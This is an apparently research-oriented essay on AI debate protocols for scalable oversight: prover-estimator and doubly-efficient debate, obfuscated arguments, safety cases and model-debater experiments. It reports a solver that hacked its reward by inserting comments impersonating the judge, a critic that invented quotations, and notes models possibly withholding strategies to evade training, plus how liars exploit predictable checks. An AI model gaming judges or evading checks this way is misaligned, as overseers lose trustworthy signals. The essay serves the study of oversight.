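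The opponent, by contrast, needs to know as much as possible about the copy. Another reader doubted that two copies of a model would each know everything the other knew, since each could spend its time on its own side of the case. The reply was that the debaters could share activations, as Irving and colleagues proposed, though this was uncertain. Saved copies suit this well because Bob can read the activations of an old copy of Alice without the copy learning anything about his later plans. Hubinger describes a form of debate in which debaters can question earlier versions of their opponent and inspect their internals.

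### Writing the answers down instead

The hidden coin is necessary in the clause game because Alice never writes down her assignment. If she does, the judge can draw a clause afterwards and look up its three values. This late coin catches a false claim with probability at least $e$, three times the guaranteed rate with copies, because Alice can't change a value between two answers. With $e = 0.1$, the two methods compare as follows:

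| | Alice writes out the assignment | The judge questions two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed chance per round | 10% | 3.3% |
| Rounds for a 95% chance | 29 | 89 |
| Values Alice has to supply | All of them | 356 |
| Values the judge reads | 87 | 356 |
| What has to stay secret | Nothing, once she has finished | The clause, from the second copy |

For a formula with 1,000 variables, writing everything down is clearly better because the judge reads less and a leak can't spoil the test. For a formula with a billion variables, questioning copies saves Alice a lot of writing, provided she can work out one value without working out the rest. Chen, Kalai and Xi's checksums would shorten what she has to send, but she would still have to compute every value first.

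A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested much the same approach for whole debates. Each debater would write out a detailed argument in language the judge could understand, read the other's, and then quote short passages from it. According to the reply, this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But the debaters need time to write the whole argument, so with polynomial-time debaters the method reaches only MA.

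But Barnes and Christiano's limit for debaters with realistic computing power is also MA when they can use cross-examination. For these debaters, hiding the path or the question is therefore mainly a way to save work. It makes the most sense when a debater could answer any one of a huge number of questions but couldn't answer them all in advance.

In disputes about meaning, often only a few of the possible questions turn out to matter. Suppose an argument uses 500 technical terms, each with ten borderline cases that might matter. Settling every case in advance, at 200 characters each, would take a million characters, and the opponent might still raise one that wasn't covered. With saved copies, the opponent can ask about only the cases that turn out to matter. If there are three, the answers take at most 600 characters.

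## Protocols with proofs for debaters of limited power

The NEXP argument and the theorems on refereed games assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed two protocols for debaters with limited power. In doubly-efficient debate (2023), one debater writes out the whole argument, and both supply random numbers along the way. In prover-estimator debate (2025, revised in July 2026), one debater splits the claim into parts, the other gives each part a probability, and the first debater chooses which part to continue with. Both protocols use random draws, but neither proof requires the judge to keep a draw secret.

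### Predicting human judgement step by step

Doubly-efficient debate gets its name because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. If a computation takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs only modestly more than $T$ steps to defend the right answer, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Some of the steps can be human judgements. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search the literature, drop every study with a clear methodological flaw and analyse the rest. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of opinion, and if three quarters of people would say that a certain study has one, no single verdict is correct. The protocol therefore treats each human answer as random, and Alice predicts its probability. Each step goes like this:

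1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes, here 3/4.
2. A separate copy of each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
4. If the result is at most 3/4, Alice records a yes, and otherwise a no.
5. Bob either lets the step stand or disputes it.

A dispute ends the debate. The judge then asks many people the question, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her probability. If Bob disputes nothing, the verdict is the result of the last step.

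This solves the problem of noisy simulations that Irving and colleagues described, because Alice chooses the probabilities but not the outcomes, and Bob can dispute the probabilities.

### Two numbers, one fair draw

Suppose Alice's copy supplies 0.62 and Bob's supplies 0.48. The sum is 1.10, and dropping the whole number gives 0.10. This is like Alice picking a starting point on a circle one metre round and Bob choosing how far to walk along it. If Bob is honest, his distance is equally likely to be anything from zero to one metre, so the end point is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, wherever Alice started. The same holds if Alice is honest and Bob is not. One honest debater is therefore enough to make the draw fair, and the judge doesn't have to supply any randomness.

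The argument fails if a dishonest debater sees the other number first. If Alice wants the result to be 0.10 and knows that Bob has said 0.48, she says 0.62. The numbers therefore come from separate copies, and each stays hidden from the opposing side until both are fixed, after which everyone can see them. The honest debater's number also has to be random. If a model asked for a random number usually says 0.37, its opponent can choose a number that will usually give the result it wants.

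Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also wrote the main proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. That version takes its random numbers from an outside source, so the debaters don't need to hide anything from each other. The original version needs brief secrecy only because it lacks a source that both sides trust.

### The price of sensitivity

Errors in Alice's probabilities can be too small to detect at any one step and still add up over the whole plan. The guarantee therefore depends on a constant $K$ such that, if every probability of a human answer shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final result shifts by less than $K\delta$. When the result depends on a single judgement, $K$ is about 1. When 1,000 near-certain judgements all have to come out yes, $K$ is about 1,000, because lowering each probability by 0.0001 lowers the chance of a final yes by almost 0.1.

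The number of human answers that the judge collects on a disputed step is

$$192\,(150K)^2 \ln 100.$$

For $K=1$ the formula gives about 19.9 million human judgements, and for $K=10$ about two billion. The number doesn't depend on the length of the plan, which is why the theorem describes the amount of human judgement as constant. But people could also carry out the plan themselves, which takes at most $T$ answers and gives the right result with probability at least 2/3. By this formula, a disputed debate saves human work only if the plan needs more than about 20 million judgements.

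The formula probably overstates how many answers the judge needs. The judge must measure a probability to within 1/1,200 and be wrong at most one time in fifty, which takes about two million answers by ordinary sampling theory. The Lean version, which the paper recommends in cases of doubt, uses different constants. The honest debaters also have to estimate probabilities. For a plan with 1,000 steps and $K=1$, each of them must sample about 50 million predicted answers per step under the formula, unless they already know how people would respond.

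If the claim is true, the plan itself produces a yes with probability at least 2/3. Allowing for small errors in Alice's probabilities and for mistakes in sampling leaves

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{150}\right)\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^2 \approx 0.63,$$

which the theorem rounds down to 3/5. For a false claim, the corresponding sum is $1/3+1/150+1/25+1/50 = 2/5$. Most of the remaining doubt therefore comes from the plan, not from the debate. A majority vote over about 130 debates reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to 1%.

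### When the draws have to come

Alice must not know the draws for later steps while she is still writing earlier ones. Suppose a plan uses 12,000 judgements, each equally likely to be yes or no. Its result is yes if the number of yeses is odd in both the first 6,000 and the last 6,000. This happens a quarter of the time, so Alice is wrong to claim that the result is usually yes.

With $K=2$, which is enough for this plan, the protocol has to tolerate honest errors of up to 1/2,400 in either direction. A draw lands that close to 1/2 once in 1,200 steps, and Alice can then get a yes or a no by slightly changing her stated probability. If she knew all the draws in advance, she could use one such step in each half to make the count odd, and the plan would give a yes about 99.3% of the time. If each draw comes only after she has stated her probability, she can't tell which way to change it, and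 the chance of a yes stays close to 25%.

The draws can therefore be public, but they have to come one at a time. The judge should also wait until after the dispute to pick whom to ask. The timing hardly matters with 20 million answers, but if the judge can ask only twenty people and Alice knows who they are, she can predict their answers and ignore everyone else.

### Why the debaters might not write everything out

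Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments because Alice writes out every step in a form that people could check, and Bob repeats the computation and finds any step that is wrong. However, this makes the argument long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI system that has learned shortcuts from its training data and reaches an answer quickly by steps no person could judge. If the system needs 10,000 steps and each takes another 10,000 to explain, the full argument has 100 million steps, whereas a debate that explains only the step Bob points to has 20,000.

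Bob then has to know which unexplained step is wrong, but in an obfuscated argument he doesn't. Prover-estimator debate still follows a short path through the argument but doesn't require Bob to find the error.

### Giving odds instead of pointing

Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. The debate begins with Alice saying whether the claim is true and Bob giving the probability that it is. Each round then has five steps:

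1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
3. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the judge works out whether the claim would be true in that case.
4. Alice gains points if the outcome differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
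5. Alice chooses one part, and the debate continues on it.

At the bottom, a human judgement replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds are worth at least as much as earlier ones.

Suppose the claim is false and needs all ten of its parts to be true. One part is false, but neither debater knows which. In plain debate, Bob would have to name it and would usually fail. Here he says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Every part then has a 90% chance of being true, while the whole claim has no chance, which agrees with the zero that Bob gave it at the start. (If he had treated the parts as independent, all ten would have come out true 35% of the time, and Alice could have scored on the difference.)

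Alice now has to say where Bob is wrong. If she picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. Splitting the part again doesn't help her if the new error is just as well hidden, because Bob spreads his doubt over the smaller parts in the same way.

Bob has to know what Alice knows. If she could identify the false part half the time, she would choose it, say that Bob's 90% was too high and gain 0.4 on average. Bob can prevent this by giving the part she would choose a 50% chance of being true. The proof allows this because his calculations can use Alice's abilities.

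### Probabilities that Alice cannot fault

Bob's probabilities can be far from the truth, as long as Alice can't detect the difference. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain doesn't know whether it will rain, but people with similar instruments can't profit by betting against the forecasts unless they can pick out days on which the forecasts are too high or too low on average. In the debate, computational indistinguishability means that, over many questions, no test Alice can run distinguishes real answers from answers drawn at random according to Bob's probabilities.

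*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that Bob can always find such probabilities with only moderately more computing power than Alice. In the proof, Bob starts by giving every combination the same probability. Whenever Alice has a test that detects a difference from the truth, he shifts his probabilities slightly in the direction that removes that difference. After a limited number of corrections, no test Alice can run detects a difference.

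Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but finding him requires training. The computation he needs also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts. That factor is 512 for three parts, about a billion for ten and about $10^{27}$ for thirty, so an argument that rests on thirty studies has to be split into several rounds with a few parts in each.

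### Stable and unstable arguments

The same freedom lets a dishonest Bob cast doubt on a true claim. Suppose the claim requires all ten parts to be true, and they are. Bob can again say that exactly one part is false and that he doesn't know which. His probability for each part is off by only 0.1, but his probability for the claim is 0 when it should be 1.

The proof therefore requires stability, which means that if each part is misjudged with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is the stability constant. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. If there are 60 studies, 40 are positive, and misjudging ten of those removes the majority. When the ten are chosen at random, each positive study has a 1/4 chance of being misjudged. A misjudgement rate of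 1/4 can therefore reverse the conclusion with certainty, so $\rho$ is 4. For a claim that needs all ten of its parts, $\rho$ is 10.

The protocol needs a value of $\rho$ in advance, because it sets the points for each round. With $\rho=2$ and a single split, the points for a true claim work out as follows:

| How many of the ten true parts the claim needs | Alice's points if Bob is honest | Alice's points if Bob denies the claim |
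|---|---|---|
| At least six | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All ten | 0.25 | 0.1 |

In the first row, Bob would have to make five parts look false to defeat the claim. That means being wrong by 0.5 on average, which leaves him worse off than honesty would. In the second row, he can cast so little doubt on each part that lying leaves him better off. Alice would then do better to agree with his wrong verdict, since agreement alone earns her 0.25.

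Setting $\rho$ to 10 would make honesty Bob's best choice in the second row too, but Alice's reward for a correct answer would fall to 0.01. With five levels, her reward would be one millionth, which would provide very little training signal.

The theorem about trained debaters also has strict conditions. It applies to an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy, Bob responds to it, and neither can gain much by changing. For Alice to be right more than 95% of the time with $\rho=2$ and five levels, stability may fail on at most one question in 6,400. Separately, at most one question in 6,400 may have parts that Alice can't answer.

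The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem. The earlier definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which describe one part given what is known about others. The new definition limits the error in each part's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found the error and repaired the proof.

### What a secret choice would add

Prover-estimator debate would be weaker if the judge tried to make cheating harder by secretly drawing the part on which the debate continues, instead of letting Alice pick it. Suppose a true claim has ten parts, two of which are each enough to prove it, while the other eight add nothing. To deny the claim, Bob has to call both decisive parts false. Alice picks one of these every time, while a random draw hits one only one time in five. Over five similar levels, the draw would stay on Bob's errors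 about once in 3,000 debates.

Alice's choice doesn't have to be unpredictable either. An honest Alice always picks the part where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth. The guarantee holds even if Bob knows this rule and has unlimited computing power, because he has committed to his probabilities before she chooses.

Random choice gives plain recursive debate some protection against an error that Bob can't find. If he chooses at random among $q$ parts at each of $d$ levels, he reaches the error in one of every $q^d$ debates on average, or one in 100,000 for ten parts and five levels. According to the paper, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to produce a useful training signal, or 32 for $\rho=2$ and five levels. If the claim depends on every part, $\rho$ equals $q$ and prover-estimator debate loses this advantage.

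The protocol could work without random draws. Alice's points depend on the average outcome under Bob's probabilities, and with ten parts the judge could calculate that average by going through all 1,024 combinations. Drawing at random saves the judge this work. The draw comes after both debaters have committed themselves, so nobody has to hide it.

At the bottom of the debate, a fresh copy of Alice supplies the evidence for the human judge. The protocol hides the debate from this copy, as in cross-examination, and this secrecy doesn't involve randomness.

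### Soundness was not the original problem

In the online discussion of the 2025 version, Barnes objected that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she had used to introduce obfuscated arguments. She had asked how a judge could distinguish honest arguments that nobody can fault from dishonest ones. A judge can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then completeness fails because the judge also rejects honest arguments of the same kind. She praised the technical work but thought the title was misleading.

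One reply suggested that Barnes might have understood this all along, but that the result should still change the minds of most people who knew about the problem. Irving said he agreed with her comment, then discussed plans for experiments. The designers had already written that stability was necessary for usefulness but not for safety, and that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. The 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps its title but now claims to mitigate the problem. It accepts that the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones and so rejects both.

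Barnes's objection seems right. The protocol removes the reward for an obfuscated argument, which is valuable in training, but an honest debater whose only argument is a long chain of necessary steps still can't win. Another reader pointed out that this excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct. The paper suggests having a computer check mathematical proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

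Encodings like those of Condon and colleagues aren't enough on their own for the remaining cases. They make an argument stable by spreading an error over many places, but Alice also has to know the answer to every part. If nobody can carry out the calculation, she can't answer questions about its encoded form.

Barnes also described a different goal, a protocol that detects when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there were one. The judge could then trust a long argument that depends on every step, provided the debaters understood its structure well enough to find a mistake quickly. Nobody in the discussion had such a protocol.

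### What a safety case would need from the protocol

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe to use in a particular setting. The 2025 sketch by UK AISI covers a system that does AI research inside a company and is trained by debate, with prover-estimator debate as the intended protocol. It assumes five things about the debate and the training:

- When both debaters play nearly as well as they can, the system gives wrong answers on at most a small, known share of questions.
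- Bob needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice.
- An obfuscated argument is not a winning strategy.
- Small changes in the probabilities of sub-claims don't change the final answer.
- Training actually reaches the intended equilibrium, and the models don't avoid good strategies in order to keep training from reinforcing them.

UK AISI expected a mathematical proof to support the first three. Prover-estimator debate provides one under its own conditions. The sketch offers no evidence for stability. It also describes the lack of guarantees against models that hold back good strategies as a major gap.

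The sketch also assumes that human judges make few systematic errors and that a small number of wrong answers can't cause serious harm. In the sketch, random errors are less of a concern because they should cancel out during training. None of the listed assumptions requires the judge to make a hidden choice.

Secrecy could still help when a debater defines the same term differently in different branches of the argument, a weakness that the sketch identifies. Cross-examination can expose this, and UK AISI hopes a later protocol will combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate. The fresh copy in the 2026 version covers only the evidence at the bottom of the argument, not the terms used higher up.

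One early study has tested the assumption that training reaches the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages. Most of the work used a one-billion-parameter model, and further runs used models with three and eight billion. Larger commercial models judged the claims at the bottom of the debate.

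The debaters learned almost nothing. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main run, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, the parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them close to even odds.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what current training methods can learn, and say it doesn't refute the theory. They consider the failure structural, but they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable judging as limitations. Their runs can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve, because they trained the estimator directly to give accurate probabilities rather than to win points from the prover, and they built no arguments with hidden flaws.

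## Experiments with model debaters and what they tested

None of the experiments described here varied whether the debaters could predict what the judge would check. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed when a debater had to commit, or that trained debaters against a judge whose mistakes they could learn.

### Fixing the lie in the image game

In the 2018 image game, where the debaters reveal single pixels to a classifier, the honest debater won far more often when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When the liar had to commit, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies on each image, and the liar won the image if any of the nine succeeded. The gain therefore comes almost entirely from timing, since the uncommitted liar could wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels fit. A correction for noise in the search added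 just over one point.

Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving second. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when the liar moved first. With commitment, those rates rose to 83.8% and 86.7%.

The judge in this game was a small neural network, trained on randomly chosen pixels and then left unchanged. The debaters' search program could run this network 10,000 times before each move. Commitment made a difference of up to 25 percentage points even though the debaters could compute the judge's verdict on any set of pixels in advance.

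A 2026 reworking of the game comes closer to testing a random check. Its judge sees four of an image's 36 cells, and its debaters search every possible move. It also includes consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer without an opponent, here by naming a class of image and picking all four cells. With a judge trained on random cells, the adviser's answers became less accurate as it searched harder for persuasive cells. Across six sets of images, its accuracy ended 3 to 23 points below that of an adviser who named a class and then had the cells drawn at random. When an opponent chose half the cells, accuracy ended between 4 points below and 2 points above that of the adviser with random cells.

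A random draw therefore protected this judge about as well as an opponent did. The draw is a late coin because it happens after the adviser has named a class. Suppose an image shows an 8 and the judge will see one of three cells, drawn at random. To the judge, two of the cells look like part of an 8 and the third looks like part of a 3. An adviser who knows the judge will see the third cell will say 3, but one who has to answer before the draw should say 8, because the judge will accept that answer two times in three.

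If the adviser could foresee the draw, it could always name the class that the judge would infer from the four cells. For handwritten digits, that class is right only 60.6% of the time. The reworking didn't test this condition, although comparing it with the late draw would show directly what unpredictability adds. The result also depends on the subject, because most patches of a picture contain some information about the whole, but a few random lines from a novel are rarely enough to answer a question about its plot.

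The advantage of debate disappeared when the judge was instead trained on the evidence that the players chose. On handwritten digits, a judge who could see the named class was right 94.4% of the time with the lone adviser and at most 94.1% with debate. Much of the opponent's benefit to a judge without this training had come from keeping the adviser away from the few sets of cells that fooled the judge.

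### How a model learns its judge's mistakes

Language models make mistakes as judges too, and a model trained on such a judge's verdicts can learn those mistakes. Earlier work mainly tested whether training debaters helps the judge, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that it did on a reading task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied the effect on the model that has to solve the problem. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses one model's verdicts as the reward for training another. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task.

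The team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and stayed the same throughout. When the solver had no opponent, its reward kept rising, but its share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

The solver's main trick was to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

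Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge eight times for each solution and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. The solver could not have predicted any single verdict, but training responds to averages. Suppose a trick raises the chance of a favourable vote from 50% to 70%. The average of eight votes typically varies by about 17 points from one solution to the next, which nearly hides the 20-point gain. When the reward is averaged over a thousand solutions, the variation shrinks to about half a point, and the gain is obvious.

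Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. When solvers had only a fifth of the training problems, the one trained on the true answers did much worse on new problems, while the one trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward.

Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The same model played both roles, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers, and it stayed near its peak as training continued. This lasting accuracy is a stronger result than the two-point gain over training without a critic, which is less certain than the reported 99.9% probability implies because the calculation treats several attempts at the same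 problem as independent.

The critic also exploited weaknesses in the judge. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack nearly all of them. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues had to cap its critiques at between 50 and 150 words, which may also have kept it from explaining subtle errors.

### Whether random checks would have helped

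Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. This applies to a judge who picks checks at random from a fixed list, because the model can learn what works best on average over the list without foreseeing the next check.

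Choosing randomly between judges helps only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose one judge falls for fake comments and another for long equations. If a solution can contain both, the solver will use both, and the random choice makes no difference. But if fake comments make the second judge suspicious, neither trick works more than half the time, and a correct solution that convinces both judges becomes the better choice. If the solver knew which judge it would face, it could always pick the right trick. In the DeepMind experiment, the same model cast all eight votes, so the same weaknesses affected every vote.

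Random spot-checks by a person would have exposed the fake comments quickly. If 90% of solutions contain them, three randomly chosen solutions have a 99.9% chance of including at least one. A flaw that appears in most solutions is far easier to find than one false leaf among a million. A late coin is enough to choose which solutions to check, provided the solver can't predict it. If the solutions meant for human readers came from problems with a distinctive format, the solver could learn to leave out the comments only in those solutions.

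Removing the habit with the same checks is harder. If the comments raise the reward by 0.2 on a scale from zero to one, and a person reads one solution in fifty, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed 9.8 for the comments to lower the average reward. Such large, rare penalties would make the reward very noisy.

Some tricks don't require random checks. In another run, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution. If half the quotations were invented, three random checks would find at least one invented quotation 87.5% of the time, but a simple program could compare every quotation with the original.

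Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. The solver's answers improved there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it often began by agreeing with the solution, then attacked it harshly in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

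Checking a random step of the solution would help only if the judge trusted the check more than the critic. Ending the debate at random would address the delay directly. If the judge tosses a coin after the critic's first turn and ends the debate on heads, a critic that opened with praise will probably lose half its debates. The toss can be public because the critic has already taken its first turn.

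The opponent may also have to keep changing. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, debates with critics that did not train along with the solver did no better than runs without a critic. A solver can learn to anticipate an unchanging critic, so this is weak evidence that predictable criticism loses its value, though those critics may instead have been worse at the task. Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment that selected the best of many sampled arguments instead of training the debaters. Adding a critic improved accuracy there, but optimising the critic added little.

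### Judges who don't carry out the check

An unpredictable check is useful only if the judge carries it out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that judges differed greatly in whether they carried out such checks. They did not train any models. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The tests covered five pairs of debaters and judges, with 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles.

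For three pairs, debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, by 14 to 16 points over consultancy. With simpler instructions for the judge, one of these gains fell to 7 points. The other two pairs showed no detectable gain.

In a review of correct verdicts from debates, the three judges that benefited had worked through the answer themselves at least 91% of the time. A judge that did not benefit worked through the answer in 82% of cases without a critic but only 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's objection rather than test it. If a judge carries out only three in ten of the checks it draws, its chance of finding one false claim among ten falls from 10% to 3%.

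Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge verifies what the critic says. With only five pairs, they can't distinguish the effect of this condition from that of general ability. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

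### What a silent judge gives up

A judge who hides every concern also makes it harder for the honest debater to help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, human judges shared their current beliefs with the debaters and asked them questions. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, debate was effective with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters.

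Suppose a judge has one serious doubt, which could be any of ten, and a debater can address two doubts per turn. The honest debater can deal with the doubt in the next turn if the judge names it, but needs three turns on average to reach it if the judge stays silent. A silent judge also loses the chance to clear up a simple misunderstanding before the debate builds on it.

However, telling both debaters what the judge doubts also shows a dishonest debater which points the judge already accepts. The judge can partly avoid this by saying openly what is unclear but choosing which claims to verify in a separate random draw. This works only if the draw doesn't favour the claims the judge has just asked about.

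Model judges may lose little accuracy when they can't ask questions. Elasky and colleagues left out judge questions after finding no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs with one model, and they note that earlier work by Khan and colleagues found much the same result. These findings aren't a good reason to expect the same of human judges, who may need an unfamiliar term explained before they can follow the rest of the debate.

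An erratic judge can also make it harder for a model to learn to persuade honestly. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to convince their judge of the right verdict for both correct and incorrect solutions. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model learned to classify solutions quite well when its reward depended directly on its own verdict. This may be because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or because the judge rarely changed its verdict. If noise is the reason, adding randomness to the verdict would hurt the honest side too.

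### Noise that helps debaters learn

Randomness has a different role in algorithms that learn to play games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the best reply to the opponent's past moves will keep switching moves and may never settle on a strategy, because a small change in the opponent's record can completely change the best reply.

Adding noise makes these changes gradual. If a debater estimates the value of one argument at 0.51 and another at 0.49, and always picks the higher value, it chooses the first argument every time and switches entirely if the estimates trade places. If it first adds a separate random number between 0 and 1 to each estimate, it chooses the first argument 52% of the time, and 48% of the time after the estimates trade places. In small proof-of-concept experiments on debate, smoothing the debaters' replies led to better play than the comparison methods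 did.

This noise is meant to prevent sudden changes in strategy, so it works even if the opponent knows exactly how the debater adds it. The DeepMind training used randomness to spread the training over all the turns of a debate, not to check what the debaters said. For each problem, it picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of that turn and used the differences in reward as the training signal.

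### An experiment that would separate surprise from secrecy

An experiment on foreseeable checks needs a proposer who knows where the flaw is and a critic who doesn't. Debates about the output of a long computer program would suit this. The proposer would get a complete record of the program's run, while the critic and the judge would see only the program. In half the debates, the proposer would have to defend a wrong output.

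Each debate would go as follows:

1. The proposer divides the run into ten stretches and writes a claim about each.
2. The judge asks one question about each stretch.
3. The proposer answers all ten questions, and the critic comments.
4. A computer reruns three randomly drawn stretches and reports any conflict with the claims or answers.
5. The judge accepts or rejects the output.

On half the programs, the proposer would have to make exact claims, giving the value of every variable at the start and end of a stretch. Because the starting state is known, the proposer can't reach a wrong output without making a false claim about at least one stretch. On the other half, the proposer could use at most ten words per claim, which would let it decide the details when it answers the questions.

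The experiment would compare five conditions. The last two columns give the chance that the computer reruns the false stretch, assuming there is only one and the proposer makes full use of what it knows.

| Condition | When the judge draws | When the proposer learns the result | Exact claims | Short claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rerun | Never | Never | 0% | 0% |
| Foreseeable | Before the claims | Before writing them | 0% | 0% |
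| Open questioning | After the claims | Before answering | 30% | 0% |
| Hidden | After the claims | After answering | 30% | 30% |
| Late | After the answers | After answering | 30% | 30% |

In the open and hidden conditions, the judge uses the draw to ask more searching questions about the three chosen stretches and routine questions about the other seven. In the late condition, all ten questions are routine. With short claims, comparing the open and hidden conditions would therefore measure the value of keeping the draw secret. Comparing the hidden and late conditions would show whether better questions are worth the risk that their wording reveals the draw.

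The main measures would be the share of wrong outputs the judge accepts and the share of correct outputs it rejects. The experimenters should also record where the proposer puts the false stretch and whether the judge acts on the result of the rerun. To detect leaks in the hidden condition, a separate model could read the questions and guess which stretches the judge had drawn. If the questions leaked nothing, its guesses would be right 30% of the time.

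The proposer would have to train separately in each condition so that it can learn to exploit what it knows. Five training runs per condition would make 25 in total. Each trained proposer would defend 2,000 wrong outputs with exact claims and 2,000 with short ones, and the same numbers of correct outputs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, this design would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points, allowing for three planned comparisons. The expected effect is larger. If the judge would otherwise accept 40% of wrong outputs, exposing 30% of them should reduce that figure to 28%.

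A simpler pilot could use existing models and tell them about the draw. With 976 problems, Elasky and colleagues could have detected differences of roughly three to five points on their measure, so about 1,000 programs, each used in every condition, would be a reasonable start. The experimenters should first check whether proposers who can foresee the draw move the false stretch away from the stretches the computer will rerun. If they don't, the pilot can't show what an unforeseeable draw would add, and the experimenters would have to train the proposers first.

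## How foreseeable checks lose their effect

The proposed experiment compares a draw that the proposer knows in advance with one it can't foresee. Most judges would fall somewhere in between. A person or model trying to pick sub-claims at random still picks some more often than others, and a dishonest proposer that learns the pattern can put the flaw in a sub-claim the judge is less likely to pick.

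### The least likely check

Suppose an argument has $N$ sub-claims, one of them false, and the judge checks sub-claim $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the liar knows these probabilities and can choose where the flaw goes, it will choose the sub-claim with the lowest one. The chance of catching it is therefore

$$\min_i p_i.$$

When the judge checks one of $N$ sub-claims, the probabilities of checking each one add up to 1, so the smallest can't exceed $1/N$, and it reaches $1/N$ only in an even draw. If a judge checks one of ten sub-claims 1% of the time and each of the others 11% of the time, a liar who puts the lie in the least-checked sub-claim has a 1% chance of being caught, compared with 10% in an even draw. Over 100 debates, the liar has a 37% chance of never being caught, compared with about one in 38,000 in an even draw.

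The statistical distance between a draw and an even draw is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. A draw within distance $d$ of even checks every sub-claim with probability at least $1/N - d$, so unevenness lowers the judge's chance of checking a given sub-claim by at most $d$. In the example, the distance is 0.09 and the judge's chance falls by exactly nine percentage points.

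Ordinary random number generators are close enough to even. If a program takes a random number from 0 to 255 and uses its last digit to pick one of ten sub-claims, six of the digits each come up 10.16% of the time and the other four each come up 9.77% of the time, so the liar gains less than a quarter of a percentage point. Long arguments need more care, because with 1,000 sub-claims, a distance of 0.001 from even is enough to leave one of them unchecked.

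The relevant probability is the chance that the judge checks a position, given everything the liar knows. Suppose a judge checks one of ten positions in each of ten debates, without repeating any. Each position is checked 10% of the time, but a liar who remembers the first debate knows that the position checked there won't be checked in the second, and can safely put the flaw there.

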